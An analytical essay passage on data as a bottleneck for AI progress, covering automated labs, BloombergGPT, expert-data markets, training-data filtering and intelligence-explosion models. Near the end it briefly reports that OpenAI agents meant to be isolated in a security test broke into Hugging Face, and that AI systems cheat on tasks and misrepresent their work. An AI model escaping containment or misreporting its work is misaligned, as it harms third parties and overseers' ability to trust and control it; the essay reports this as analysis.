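People did much of the work that made the improvement possible. Ginkgo's staff wrote all the robots' instructions, grew the bacteria, prepared the lysate, bought and mixed the ingredients, and loaded the machines. When GPT-5 noted in round 0 that identical mixtures were giving very different results, staff diluted some solutions and changed others so that the robots could dispense them accurately. The typical variation between copies fell to 17 per cent, from more than 40 on some early plates. Staff also ran the final tests by hand, in small tubes that let in more oxygen. In the robots' 384-well plates, the cheapest mixture produced only 0.29 grams per litre, about a tenth of what it produced in the tubes.

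The largest single improvement came in round 3, when GPT-5 got Olsen's paper and better tools, and Ginkgo introduced a better lysate and a new DNA design. No round tested one of these changes alone, so nobody can say how much each contributed.

By a rough calculation from the published prices, using less lysate and DNA accounts for $330 of the $390 saved on each litre. Olsen's mixture cost $1,676 a litre, including about $1,530 for these two ingredients. GPT-5's cheapest mixture cost about $1,280, including about $1,200 for them. But people apparently chose how much lysate and DNA to use, since according to the methods section the amounts were the same in almost every reaction. If Olsen's mixture had used those amounts and still yielded as much protein, it would have cost about $560 a gram, and that reduction is half of the total improvement. The other half came from cheaper ingredients and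 a higher yield, some of which was probably due to the better lysate.

GPT-5's part still wasn't trivial, because the new mixtures produced more protein with less lysate, and less lysate would normally mean less protein. But saying that GPT-5 cut the cost by 40 per cent gives it too much credit. A fair test would give the same robots, materials and number of plates to an experienced biochemist or to ordinary optimisation software. Smith and colleagues report no such comparison, so their experiment can't separate the value of a reasoning model from the value of trying 36,000 mixtures.

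The trade outlet The Decoder also calls the limitations significant in *OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks build an autonomous lab*. One is that the team optimised the mixture for a single protein that is unusually easy to measure because it glows. When the researchers used one of the best mixtures to make 12 other proteins, only six showed up clearly in a standard test. A laboratory that wanted one of the other six might have to search for a different mixture.

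### What sped up and what kept its pace

OpenAI's *GPT-5 lowers protein synthesis cost* describes repeated experimentation as the bottleneck in much of biology and automated laboratories as a way to remove it. The project removed part of that bottleneck. It produced almost 150,000 data points, which would take a person more than a year at one reaction a minute, 40 hours a week.

A batch needs about 20 hours to make its protein, however quickly GPT-5 designs it. These reactions were only a small part of the six-month project, since six batches in a row would take five days. As with the F-1 engine, most of the time went on preparing materials, running the equipment and deciding what to change. A better-organised laboratory could save much of that time. The supply of ingredients might be harder to speed up. GPT-5 proposed various enzymes that could have helped, but the team left most of them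 out because it couldn't buy them.

Medicine has much longer waits, but AI can shorten some of them by finding better drugs, which need smaller trials. The consultant Tim Dasey argues in *AI Acceleration Has Natural Speed Bumps* that clinical trials can't go faster because they depend on how quickly a disease progresses, patients enrol and organisations act. He is right about the disease, but patients can enrol faster and organisations can act faster. A standard rule is that a trial needs about 16/d² patients in each group, where d is the drug's average effect divided by the normal variation between patients. If d is 0.25, each group needs 256 patients. If AI finds a drug with twice the effect, each group needs only 64, and the hospital can enrol them sooner.

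But a trial that measures five-year survival takes five years, whether it has 64 patients or 256. Doctors can sometimes measure something quicker, such as whether a tumour shrinks, much as the F-1's engineers set off bombs instead of waiting for an instability. They first need evidence that the quicker measurement predicts survival, which comes from following earlier patients for years.

Chan, Winter and colleagues think AI progress could become extremely fast, but in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) they accept that advances in biology may have to wait for slower, noisier or more expensive feedback from the real world. They add that these delays don't affect good and bad uses equally. AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture a vaccine and give it to one patient at a time.

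## Data that owners keep back

In 2023 Bloomberg, which sells financial data, trained its own language model on its records, as Lee expects firms with valuable records to do. Unlike the five drug companies that pooled their protein structures, it shared neither the records nor the model. But it published a detailed account of the work, and other researchers soon compared the model with GPT-4, which OpenAI had presumably built without Bloomberg's records.

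### What Bloomberg's archive contained

Over forty years, Bloomberg's analysts have collected financial documents for the Bloomberg Terminal, a paid service that gives investors prices, news and analysis. Wu, İrsoy and colleagues (2023) used this material to train BloombergGPT, a model with 50.6 billion parameters. They combined 363 billion tokens of financial documents with 345 billion tokens of public text, such as Wikipedia, and trained the model for 53 days on 512 graphics processors. *FinGPT* (2023), which presents an open alternative, puts the cost at $2.67 million.

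Most of the archive was not secret. Web pages made up 82 per cent of the financial documents, and Bloomberg's own news and analysis only about 1 per cent. The rest were news from other publishers, press releases and the reports that companies have to file with regulators. When Wu and colleagues tested how well the model predicted new financial documents, its lead over other models was largest on these filings. Anyone can read them, but most are PDF files, and the usual training collections had left them out. So part of Bloomberg's advantage came from collecting and cleaning documents, which a competitor could do without asking permission.

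Even so, the team had less data than it wanted. According to the Chinchilla law, it needed about 1.1 trillion tokens to make the best use of its computing budget. It could have added more general text, but it wanted at least half of the data to be about finance. It used 569 billion tokens, or 11 per parameter, compared with Chinchilla's 20. It stopped there because the error on text it had set aside was no longer falling, so it is unclear how much the model would have gained from more data.

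Wu and colleagues compared BloombergGPT with three openly available general models, GPT-NeoX, OPT and BLOOM. On five public tests of financial language, BloombergGPT averaged 62.5 out of 100 and the best of the other models averaged 54.4. On five internal tests the gap was much wider, at 62.5 to 35.8. In most of these tests, the model must judge whether a text is good, bad or neutral news for a company. The answer can depend on who is reading, since a plan to cut 10,000 jobs sounds bad but may please investors.

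The internal tests probably exaggerate how much the archive helped. The widest gap was on news stories about companies, where BloombergGPT scored 79.6 and the others between 14 and 21. Choosing among the three answers at random would score at least 33 on average, so the other models were probably repeating the same wrong answer. That suggests they misinterpreted the task, which is a different problem from lacking financial knowledge. Another test required more knowledge, because the models had to give the stock symbols of companies mentioned in a text, such as INTC for Intel. The gap there was much smaller, with BloombergGPT averaging 64.8 and OPT 58.8.

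### GPT-4 without the archive

A few months later, *Are ChatGPT and GPT-4 General-Purpose Solvers for Financial Text Analytics?* (Li, Chan and colleagues, 2023) reported GPT-4's scores on the same five kinds of public test, alongside BloombergGPT's scores from Bloomberg's own paper. The last column of the table gives the scores of much smaller models, each trained for one task.

| Public test | BloombergGPT | GPT-4 | Small model trained for the task |
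|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about company earnings reports | 43.4 | 76.5 | 61.2 |
| Sentiment of financial news and posts | 75.1 | 88.1 | 87.1 |
| Sentiment of sentences from financial news | 51 | 86 | 84 |
| Classifying headlines about gold | 82.2 | 86.0 | 95.4 |
| Finding names in financial agreements | 60.8 | 56.7 | 82.7 |

GPT-4 did better than BloombergGPT on four of the five tests. It led by 33 points on the earnings report test, where a model has to find the right figures in a table and calculate with them over several questions. Human experts scored 89.4 on that test. Li and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 did better because it was larger. That is plausible, but OpenAI has not disclosed GPT-4's size or training data. GPT-4 may have learned from many of the same web pages as BloombergGPT, and perhaps from the public tests themselves. Nobody has published GPT-4's scores on Bloomberg's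 internal tests, where knowledge of the company's own standards should help most.

The small models are better evidence for Lee. On the last test, a simple program trained on similar financial agreements scored 82.7, far more than either large model. The same program scored only 17.2 when trained on ordinary text. For picking names out of contracts, a modest number of examples of exactly the right kind helped more than an enormous amount of general text. But GPT-4 did better than the specialised model on questions that needed reasoning. These results are from 2023, and later general models may have overtaken the small ones on the other tests too.

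### Letting an AI look things up

Bloomberg trained BloombergGPT on its archive, but the model "is actually not used at all in any of our products", the executive Wayne Barlow says in A-Team Insight's *Inside Bloomberg’s ASKB Roadmap*. Bloomberg's AI assistant, ASKB, instead combines models bought from AI companies, models anyone can download and some small ones Bloomberg builds itself. According to The Trade's *Bloomberg embeds agentic AI into the Terminal*, ASKB bases its answers on Bloomberg's own data and links to the documents it used.

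The assistant searches the archive when a user asks a question, and a language model writes an answer from the passages it finds, so the model doesn't need to have learned the facts in training. *FinGPT* criticized BloombergGPT because a model trained on financial news soon goes out of date and is expensive to retrain. Searching an archive solves that problem too. It also suits the owner of the records, who can charge for access and end it at any time, whereas knowledge is hard to remove from a model once it has learned from a document.

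Bloomberg's *The Next Evolution of ASKB* (2026) announces that customers can now let the assistant search their own files and three months of their chat messages. Customers send about 40 million chat messages a day, many of them about what a contact thinks of a price or company. Such opinions are very close to the passing, local knowledge that Hayek had in mind. The assistant can summarise what a trader's contacts said about oil that morning, but other users can't see the trader's files unless the trader shares them with colleagues at the same firm.

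According to A-Team Insight, Bloomberg needs additional consent to train generative models to summarise or reproduce a customer's content, though it may use content to test and develop the product if the customer opts in. Nihill (2025) reports in *Inside the Bloomberg Terminal's AI* that the company also says it doesn't sell customers' data. These are Bloomberg's own assurances, which customers have few ways to check.

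Some owners prefer to supply every AI they can. Third Bridge, which interviews industry experts for investors, has more than 100,000 transcripts. Its paying clients can search them through ASKB, ChatGPT, Claude and several specialised financial services. Third Bridge presumably earns more by making its transcripts available wherever its clients work than it would by supplying only one AI.

Lee predicted that the best AI for each field would come from the firms that know the field, or from their partners. Bloomberg's ASKB fits the part about partners. Only Bloomberg can offer its whole archive, but some of the models that reason about it come from AI companies that sell them to everyone. A law firm or hospital could use the same models with its own records. We may therefore get many specialised AI products, as Lee expects, built on a few general models.

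That is less reassuring than the competitive economy Lee describes. Owners of records keep some power, because they can raise the price, refuse, or switch to another developer's model. But a developer with thousands of such customers doesn't depend on any one of them, and each improvement to its general model helps in every field. A-Team Insight expects competition in financial AI to depend less on the models than on the data they use. If so, Lee is right that data will be scarcer than models in finance, but he may still be wrong about how many separate AIs there will be.

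### Buying what people know

Looking up documents doesn't help much when nobody has written the knowledge down. In his first essay, Lee wrote that a lot of economically important knowledge is locked up in people's brains and private databases. An investment bank can refuse to share its files, but it can't stop former employees from selling their skills.

OpenAI is reportedly buying those skills in a project code-named Mercury. El Chmouri (2025), in *OpenAI looks to replace the drudgery of junior bankers’ workload*, reports from internal documents that more than 100 former investment bankers were writing prompts and building financial models for $150 an hour. A financial model is a spreadsheet that calculates, for example, what a company would be worth under different assumptions about its sales. The bankers had worked at firms including Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley, and each built one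 model a week, according to The Decoder's *Bloomberg: OpenAI trains AI to take on junior banking tasks*.

The reports don't give the time needed to build each financial model. If it takes 20 hours, each one costs $3,000, and 100 people would produce about 5,000 a year for $15 million. A large AI company can easily afford that, but 5,000 examples may not be enough, because current AI systems often need far more examples than a trainee banker does.

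These examples are valuable because they can record the steps of the work. Tom Davidson points out in his Forethought essay on data bottlenecks that earlier training data often contained only finished financial models, not the steps used to build them. Reed made the same complaint about most kinds of work. A recording can also capture some of the tacit knowledge that Lee thought would be hard to get. For example, it can show that a banker checks one cell before another, even if she can't explain why.

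Companies also pay experts to write tasks for models, rather than to demonstrate them, in what are called reinforcement-learning environments. Each environment gives the model some files, a goal and tools, and the model's output is scored by a program or against a written marking scheme. Mechanize, a start-up, builds such environments out of real software. A task might be to recreate an existing program, and the score could depend on whether the copy behaves like the original.

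With this method, an expert can teach a model to do something she can't do herself. In Forethought's example, she sets a task she couldn't solve but whose answer she can check. If the model solves it, its solution is better than any demonstration she could have sold. So an AI trained by paid experts need not be limited to their level, as long as they can recognise a good answer more easily than they can produce one. This is often the case for software, but less so for a decision to buy another company, because the result may not be clear for years.

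The trade in human expertise has grown quickly. Mercor, which finds qualified specialists for AI companies, was reportedly taking in about $2 billion a year by mid-2026, and its competitor Surge AI about $1 billion, according to Forethought. These sums are higher than what AI companies spend on top experts, because they include the firms' margins, simpler work by people without special qualifications, and sales to customers that don't develop AI.

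Hiring former employees works best for skills that many people have. Thousands of people know how to value a company, so no bank can keep the method secret. But perhaps only a few dozen people know how to run a particular machine in a chip factory, and their employer can pay them to stay or make them sign confidentiality agreements. Former employees also can't sell information they never had, such as the results of tests their employer ran after they left.

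### Davidson's case for a sale

Davidson expects private data to be a problem only fairly briefly. Even once AI can learn a job from as few examples as a person needs, AI companies would still have to find out how people do thousands of jobs. He suggests that 1,000 people in each job could record their screens and wear head-mounted cameras for four months, which would provide about 330 years of experience per job.

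At 2,000 working hours a year, 330 years is about 660,000 hours, not much more than the 447,000 hours of driving in Waymo's study. Waymo's models needed that much for a single skill and were still improving as researchers added more data and compute. So with today's methods, the recordings might not be enough for harder jobs. Davidson's plan depends on the better learning methods arriving first. If they do, money shouldn't be a serious obstacle. Recording 1,000 people in each of 1,000 occupations, and paying each person $10,000, would cost $10 billion.

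The 330 years of recordings are also less varied than the total suggests, because they all cover the same four months. They might miss an accountant's busy season. A manager who approves a new factory in the first month won't know by the fourth whether it was a good decision. Recording more people over the same four months wouldn't solve these problems. Older records could fill some of the gap, since companies usually know how their past decisions turned out, but AI companies would need access to those records.

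Forethought considers the possibility that firms will refuse to share their data. A company that depends on private knowledge has a good reason to refuse, because an AI that learned from its data could later work for its competitors. Davidson gives two replies.

Davidson first argues that the AI company can offer a lot of money. Suppose a firm's private knowledge is worth $100 million in future profits to the firm, and $300 million to the whole economy once an AI can use it everywhere. If the AI company could collect most of that larger value, it could pay the firm $200 million and both would gain. Davidson thinks firms don't sell their data today mainly because AI can't yet create enough value from it to justify such a price.

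He finds his second reply, the exclusive deal, more convincing, because competitors couldn't use a model trained on the firm's data, so the firm could automate its work without giving up what makes it special. The model would learn more slowly than if several firms pooled their data, and the drug companies' experience with protein structures suggests this could matter.

ASKB suggests a third arrangement, in which the firm lets a general model read its records but not learn from them. This is already common, and it makes both of Davidson's deals less attractive to the firm, which can get much of the benefit without selling anything. It is a worse deal for the AI company, because its model becomes more useful to that customer but no better at the work in general.

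### Why the deals may fail

The owner of a profitable firm may refuse a generous offer because he enjoys running the firm. The two sides may also disagree about what the data are worth. Owners tend to overvalue their own data, and they have a reason to exaggerate to get a better price. Davidson compares this to the way countries sometimes go to war because they disagree about who would win, even though both would be better off with a settlement.

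Some owners may also withhold their data to collect rents, meaning income from controlling something scarce. Forethought illustrates this with three imaginary companies that supply bread, butter and cheese to the sandwich industry, each making $1 a year. If an AI company could learn from all three, the industry's profits would triple. Learning from only two would bring a smaller gain, so a company that refused would be in a very strong bargaining position.

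| Companies that sell their data | Total profit | Each seller's share | Share of a company that refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $3 | – | $1 |
| Two | $5 | $0.50 | $4 |
| All three | $9 | $3, if they split it equally | – |

No two companies will sell first, because each one's profit would fall from $1 to 50 cents. Even if all three were about to sell, any one could pull out and make $4 instead of $3. So the data may stay private although all three companies would be better off selling. The companies could try to solve this with a contract that takes effect only when all three have signed, because a company that pulled out would then make only $1. The last one to sign could still demand more than a third. Davidson isn't sure how realistic the example is but considers it a coherent possibility.

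The example works because bread, butter and cheese are complements. If all three companies made bread and knew roughly the same things, the result would be the opposite. The AI company would need only one of them, and each would want to sell first because the other two would then have little left to sell. An owner can slow an AI down only if the owner's knowledge is hard to get elsewhere. That is probably true of some manufacturers and many armies, but it isn't true of most banks or accountants, even if each has a private archive. Reed thinks data holders have more power than they realise, which is probably right about those manufacturers and armies but wrong about most banks and accountants.

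Distrust could stop a deal even when both sides accept the price. A firm that grants an exclusive licence has to trust that the AI company won't use the data to improve the models it sells to others. A breach would be hard to prove, because the only visible sign might be that a competitor's AI had become slightly better at the firm's work. The mathematicians who accuse OpenAI of using their unpublished work on the Navier–Stokes problem face a similar difficulty, and their dispute is unresolved. Outside auditors could help if they had access to the AI company's training records.

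Employees may resist too, since they would be helping to train their replacements. A skilled worker who has to wear a camera can leave out the shortcuts she has learned, and the company may never notice. Bonuses or a share in the profits might persuade some employees to cooperate, and people about to retire have less to lose.

Davidson doubts that the law will be much of an obstacle. Companies already give sensitive customer data to cloud providers under standard agreements. An AI company could also do the training on the customer's own computers, and an AI could remove protected details beforehand. He accepts that heavily regulated industries could face real delays. A hospital has to think about its patients' privacy, and a rocket manufacturer has to comply with export rules whatever it agrees with the AI company.

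Davidson thinks these obstacles won't last in competitive industries, because once one company has automated its work and cut its prices, the others will have to follow or lose their customers. He guesses that AI would learn to do most of the work in such industries within a year of the end of a software intelligence explosion. The argument seems sound for companies that face competition, but an army or a tax office doesn't lose customers by keeping its data to itself. It therefore hardly applies to Lee's example, in which the owners of knowledge about making weapons would refuse to share it with a rogue AI.

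### Leaving a subject out on purpose

Withholding data slows AI progress only if it makes models less capable. Some developers have tested this by removing a subject from their training data. They did so for safety, because people who download an open model can remove safeguards that its developers added after training.

In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters. Some learned from the full collection of text, and others from a version in which an automatic filter had removed documents with information relevant to biological weapons. The filtering increased the computing required by less than 1 per cent. The filtered models did little better than guessing on multiple-choice questions related to that subject, but the researchers found no loss of ability in unrelated subjects.

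The loss was also fairly durable. The filtered models substantially resisted relearning the missing subject when the researchers trained them further on as much as 300 million tokens of text about it, or about 2,400 books of 100,000 words each. They withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models with earlier kinds of safeguard. But 300 million tokens is less than a thousandth of the text the models originally learned from, so the experiment doesn't show that the loss is permanent.

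This is good evidence for Lee, because the models had the same design and differed mainly in their training data. The models trained on filtered data couldn't reconstruct the missing facts from the other biology in that data. But these were small models, and a much larger one might infer more. The filter was also meant to remove the whole subject. When a single firm withholds its data, similar information is usually still available from competitors, textbooks and former employees, so its refusal should have a smaller effect.

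*Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (Brixi, Durrant and colleagues, 2025) describes a DNA model that gave a similar result. Evo 2 learns to predict the next letter of a genome, much as a language model predicts the next token. It learned from about 9.3 trillion letters of DNA from all the main branches of life. The largest version has 40 billion parameters, so training it took roughly ten times as much computation as training BloombergGPT. For safety, the developers left out the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other organisms with complex cells.

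Evo 2 predicted the genomes of the excluded viruses poorly and was hardly better than chance at judging how mutations would affect their proteins. It did well on many other organisms, but training on trillions of letters of their DNA had not made up for the missing viral data. Other researchers later restored part of the ability by training the model further on additional data, so this exclusion was less durable than the one in *Deep Ignorance* appears to be. The two experiments used very different kinds of model and data, and it isn't clear which difference was responsible.

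O'Brien and colleagues also found that their filtered models could use the missing information when someone put it in the prompt or gave them a search tool, much as ASKB's general models can work with an archive they never trained on. An owner who wants to keep knowledge from an AI therefore has to keep the records out of its reach while it is working, as well as out of its training data. Neither agreements about training nor a refusal to sell achieves that. Refusing access does not by itself make a record secure either. In July 2026, according to Chan and colleagues, OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated during a security test broke into the AI company Hugging Face and obtained private information.

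## Automated AI research: whether progress inside a data centre needs the outside world

An AI company doesn't have to persuade anyone to share data about AI research, because it does the research itself and can record its staff's code, experiments and results. Chan and colleagues think AI may automate this work before most other work, partly because AI companies know their own methods well, and partly because the work is mostly digital and has many clear measures of success. Edison had to wait for filaments to burn out to learn how long they lasted, but an AI company can test an idea for training a model in the same data centre where it would use it.

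A software intelligence explosion would work as a loop. A company's AI systems find better algorithms, code and training data, which the company uses to build AI systems that are more capable or cheaper to run. This gives it a larger and better research workforce, which improves the software again. AI can also help design chips, but a new chip takes years to reach a data centre, whereas a company can use an improved model almost immediately.

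The workforce for automated AI research could be very large. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI can generate about 10 trillion tokens a day. On a test of AI research skills, models used about 500,000 tokens on tasks of up to eight hours, so OpenAI's computers could do the daily work of 20 million researchers. The true number could be ten times higher or lower, and the estimate assumes that an AI as good as an expert would cost no more to run than today's models.

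AI already does some of the work of developing AI. According to Chan and colleagues, Anthropic, the developer of Claude, reports that AI wrote over 80 per cent of its approved code in May 2026, up from low single digits in January 2025. Anthropic also says that the share of its research work that AI completes with only high-level supervision rose from 1 per cent in March to 26 per cent in August. Both figures are the company's own measurements. AI systems still cheat on some tasks and misrepresent their work, and OpenAI's GPT-6 fails some debugging problems that experienced researchers can solve in hours or days.

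### The returns to research effort

Adding researchers doesn't always speed up progress, because the easy improvements run out. The Chinchilla scaling law, for example, can only be discovered once. The returns to research effort, r, measure whether a growing workforce can outpace this effect. Roughly, r is the number of times software quality doubles when the total research effort so far doubles.

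Suppose AI does all the research, so that doubling software quality also doubles the effective workforce. Chan and colleagues then get this formula for the growth rate of software quality, S:

growth rate of S = c × S^(λ − β)

Here c is a constant, λ measures how much extra research labour speeds up discovery, β measures how quickly improvements get harder to find, and r is λ/β. Each doubling of software quality takes less time than the one before if r is above 1, and more time if r is below 1.

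Chan and colleagues use average values of λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. Each doubling of S then multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or 1.31, so the next doubling takes 76 per cent as long. If the first takes 4.5 months, the second takes 3.4 and the third 2.6. Nine doublings take about 17 months, and by then progress would be more than ten times as fast as it is now. If β were 1.75 instead, r would be 0.8 and each doubling would take 27 per cent longer than the one before.

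The formula can't hold forever. If each doubling took 76 per cent as long as the one before, an infinite number of doublings would fit into 19 months. Chan and colleagues accept that this is impossible, since researchers have to solve some problems in sequence and hardware can only run so fast. So r must eventually fall below 1, but nobody knows how much progress would happen before then.

The averages come from Ho and Whitfill (2025), who compared past software progress in three fields of AI with the number of people publishing in each. Their central estimates of r range from 1.2 to 1.9. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) lists these beside his own estimate and others, including one for computer chess by Erdil and colleagues (2024).

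| Source | Field | Central estimate of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Tadepalli | AI efficiency on fixed tasks | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

Of Ho and Whitfill's ranges, only the one for language models lies entirely above 1. The range for the remaining field is the widest, from 0.38 to 2.71.

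The estimates also rely on the number of published authors, which is a crude measure of research labour, especially when companies keep much of their work secret. Existing estimates for AI research measure how efficiently developers can train a model, but the size of an AI workforce depends more directly on how efficiently they can run one. Most leave out improvements made after a model's main training, so the true r could be higher.

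The most serious omission from the estimates is computing power, which grew rapidly over the period they cover. Some software improvements help much more in large training runs than in small ones, so they would have helped less if computing power had stayed fixed, as it roughly would during a software intelligence explosion. In his Forethought essay on data bottlenecks, Davidson considers the possibility that software progress would have been half as fast without growth in training compute. That would halve r from a range of 1.2 to 1.9 to one of 0.6 to 0.95, which is too low for progress to accelerate. Davidson, who is generally optimistic about such an explosion, says this could very plausibly prevent one.

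### Cheaper researchers and better ones

Tadepalli objects to treating all research labour as one quantity, because that implies enough weak researchers could replace any strong one. He finds it implausible that any number of first-year computer-science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. He therefore measures two kinds of progress. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency is how much research it does per unit of computing power.

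In his model, an explosion needs AI's efficiency and capability to both improve fast enough. If AI only becomes more efficient, the tasks it can't do hold up the rest. If it only becomes more capable, the company has to spread the same computing power over more tasks, without gaining any more automated researchers.

Tadepalli estimates a return of 3.45 for capability and 1.07 for efficiency, and both must exceed 1 for an explosion. When he drew the uncertain inputs at random 200,000 times, both exceeded 1 in 49 per cent of the draws. He warns that this isn't the probability of an explosion, since it depends on the ranges he chose for the inputs. Efficiency was the lower of the two in 80 per cent of draws, which is a more robust result, so better measurements of how fast AI is becoming more efficient would be especially useful.

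The capability estimate relies on tests by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI. METR measures the length of the tasks that AI completes half the time, where length is the time a skilled person would need. Tadepalli assumes that AI can do every research task below a certain length and none above it. On his figures, each doubling of that length automates about 60 per cent of the research work that people still have to do. But a short task can be impossible without the right knowledge. A researcher who has spent years watching similar experiments fail may need only a minute to see that a new one isn't worth running. Tadepalli's model doesn't account separately for data or for the computing power that experiments use.

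### Can better researchers do without more experiments?

A careful researcher can save computing power by choosing experiments well, but eventually has to run them. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how far research labour can replace computing power. They looked at how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek divided their resources between staff and computing from 2014 to 2024.

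Their measure is the elasticity of substitution, σ. If wages rise by 1 per cent relative to the price of computing power, a company that wants the same research for the least money will raise its ratio of computing power to staff by σ per cent. The two inputs are substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1. In the production function used earlier for Lee's argument, σ = 1/(1 − ρ), so the strong complements had a σ of 0.5 and the substitutes a σ of 2.

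Whitfill and Wu got two estimates of σ, 2.58 and −0.10. The first means that labour can easily replace computing power. In theory σ can't be negative, but the second estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that labour can't replace computing power at all.

The estimates conflict because they measure the computing input differently. For the first estimate, Whitfill and Wu counted calculations. Calculations became much cheaper relative to wages, and the companies bought so many more that wages fell as a share of their spending. Buyers behave this way when one input can replace the other.

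For the second, they counted experiments about as large as the company's biggest training runs. If the price of a calculation halves while the biggest runs become ten times larger, one such experiment costs five times as much. If wages only double, experiments become more expensive relative to people. The companies spent a growing share of their money on computing despite this relative increase, which is how buyers behave when they can't do without an input.

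Whitfill and Wu are cautious about both results, which rest on 27 yearly observations of four companies. They had no yearly figures for the computing power used in research, so they assumed that it was always a third of what the company used for training. This implies that the number of large experiments never changed, and they acknowledge that the assumption could make the second estimate badly wrong. The ratio is also uncertain, since it came from a news report about OpenAI in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that experiments used 90 per cent of OpenAI's research and development computing power that year and final training runs used 10 per cent, though the two sources may define research and training differently.

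The choice between the estimates matters because, if labour can't replace large experiments, a software intelligence explosion would require improvements to get easier to find as software gets better. They would have to get so much easier that human researchers could start an explosion without AI, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

An AI could get around the limit by learning more from small experiments. If a result at a thousandth of full size reliably predicts the result at full size, a company can run a thousand trials with the computing power of one full-size trial. The Chinchilla law shows that some such extrapolation works. But a fixed ratio only postpones the limit, because the small experiments must grow along with the largest models, so the AI would have to keep getting better at extrapolating.

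### Fifteen per cent needed, nine per cent observed

Companies still have human researchers. Cunningham and colleagues ask whether the loop is already strong enough to sustain an acceleration without further growth in staff or computing power. They measure capability in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many AI tests into one scale. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8 differ by one point.

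Their condition is that the product of three quantities must exceed 1. The first is the return to research, which they set at 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs both roughly tripled each year. The second is how much capability rises when algorithms improve, which they put at about 6.5, meaning that doubling efficiency adds around 4.5 points. The third is how much each extra point raises research productivity. Given the first two values, the third must be more than 1/6.5, or about 15 per cent.

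To see how close AI is to this threshold, they compared Claude Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025 and scores 16 points lower. Studies from that time didn't clearly show that AI made engineers more productive. By 2026, Anthropic's engineers reported being about four times as productive with AI. Spread evenly over 16 points, a fourfold gain is about 9 per cent a point (4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09). To average 15 per cent a point, the engineers would have had to become about nine times as productive.

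Even 9 per cent is probably too high. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers overestimated their gain, and faster engineers speed up only part of the research, which also needs computing power. But 9 per cent is an average over the whole period, and Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point has been rising.

The threshold is no more certain than the gain. Cunningham and colleagues list one estimate that algorithms, counting every stage of development, become ten times as efficient each year. Using ten instead of three would raise the return to research from 1 to about 2.1 and lower the threshold from 15 per cent to about 7, below the 9 per cent observed. The threshold would rise again if research inputs have also been growing faster than assumed, and OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding models had grown a hundredfold in six months.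 Comparing 15 with 9 is therefore a useful way to organise the question, but it doesn't justify confidence that the loop is still too weak.

### Narrow and broad capabilities

Faster AI research would not necessarily make AI better at everything. Cunningham and colleagues separate the narrow capabilities that help improve algorithms from the broad ones that matter for the wider economy. Only the narrow ones feed back into AI research. An AI could become extremely good at making training cheaper, and use that skill to get even better at it, while improving only slowly at running a factory. Cunningham and colleagues mention a lack of data on practical work as one possible reason for the slower improvement.

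They think a narrow acceleration is the more likely of the two in the near term. It would probably cover mathematics and software, where a computer can check the work, and might leave messier fields far behind. A narrow system could still discover a method that learns from very few examples, and progress might then spread quickly to the messier fields.

Progress could also come in spurts within AI research itself. Suppose developing a model takes two steps that each cost $50 million, and AI learns to improve only one of them. Even if that step becomes free, the total cost only halves, and progress stalls until AI can improve the other step too. Some steps also have a limit. If a program already uses half of a chip's capacity, nobody can make it more than twice as fast on that chip.

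### Davidson's argument about data

In the Forethought essay, Davidson says data can fall short in quantity, quality or coverage. More of the same material, such as coding problems as hard as the existing ones, increases quantity. Better examples of the same skill improve quality, and examples of a skill missing from the collection extend coverage.

He thinks any of these could delay the point at which AI can match human AI researchers, and his confidence is about what happens after that point. Companies have plenty of code but few records of research taste, the judgement scientists use to choose which experiment to try. If models don't generalise widely from their training, companies may have to record researchers' screens or build practice tasks for most parts of the job.

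Davidson doesn't expect the quantity of data to matter during the explosion itself. Software progress means getting the same ability from less computing power and less data, and researchers can reuse the same data across experiments. Running more experiments takes more computing power but not more text.

Quality is a bigger problem, because companies have so far improved their data largely by drawing on what people already know. Once AI is better than the best people, companies can no longer buy better demonstrations from them. AI must then make them itself, perhaps by thinking for a long time about one problem and training the next model to reach the same answer quickly. Davidson expects this to be harder but possible, since checking an answer is often easier than finding it. He adds that companies have been getting close to the limit of human quality in many areas. If progress in those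 areas hasn't slowed, reaching the limit may have only a small effect.

The coverage problem comes from AI's uneven abilities. Davidson expects that when AI first matches human researchers overall, it will be faster and more knowledgeable than they are but worse at learning from a few examples. Today's models understand the Transformer, the design behind most language models, because people have written millions of articles and programs that explain or use it. If AI invents a replacement, it will have no such material to learn from. It might then be worse than people at working with the new design, even if it matches them on older methods.

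Davidson calls this a paradigm tax. Current models need to see an idea used in many different ways to learn it, so training the next model on the AI's paper about its invention wouldn't be enough. The company would have to generate a large collection of examples or find a way to learn from fewer. But an AI has the advantage of being able to learn from more experiments than one person can follow. If mastering a technique takes 1,000 experiments, one researcher might see the details of ten, while a company can train a model on the records of them all.

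Davidson says he would be surprised if these problems together made a software intelligence explosion take more than twice as long, though this is his judgement and he has not measured it. If the 17 months in Chan and colleagues' example doubled, a tenfold acceleration would still take less than three years.

### Whether the handicap stays the same

Davidson's argument that progress would keep accelerating depends on problems with data slowing every stage by about the same proportion. For example, three successive improvements might take 12, 9 and 6.75 months without these problems. If the problems make each take 50 per cent longer, the improvements take 18, 13.5 and about 10 months. Each still takes a quarter less time than the one before, so progress still accelerates.

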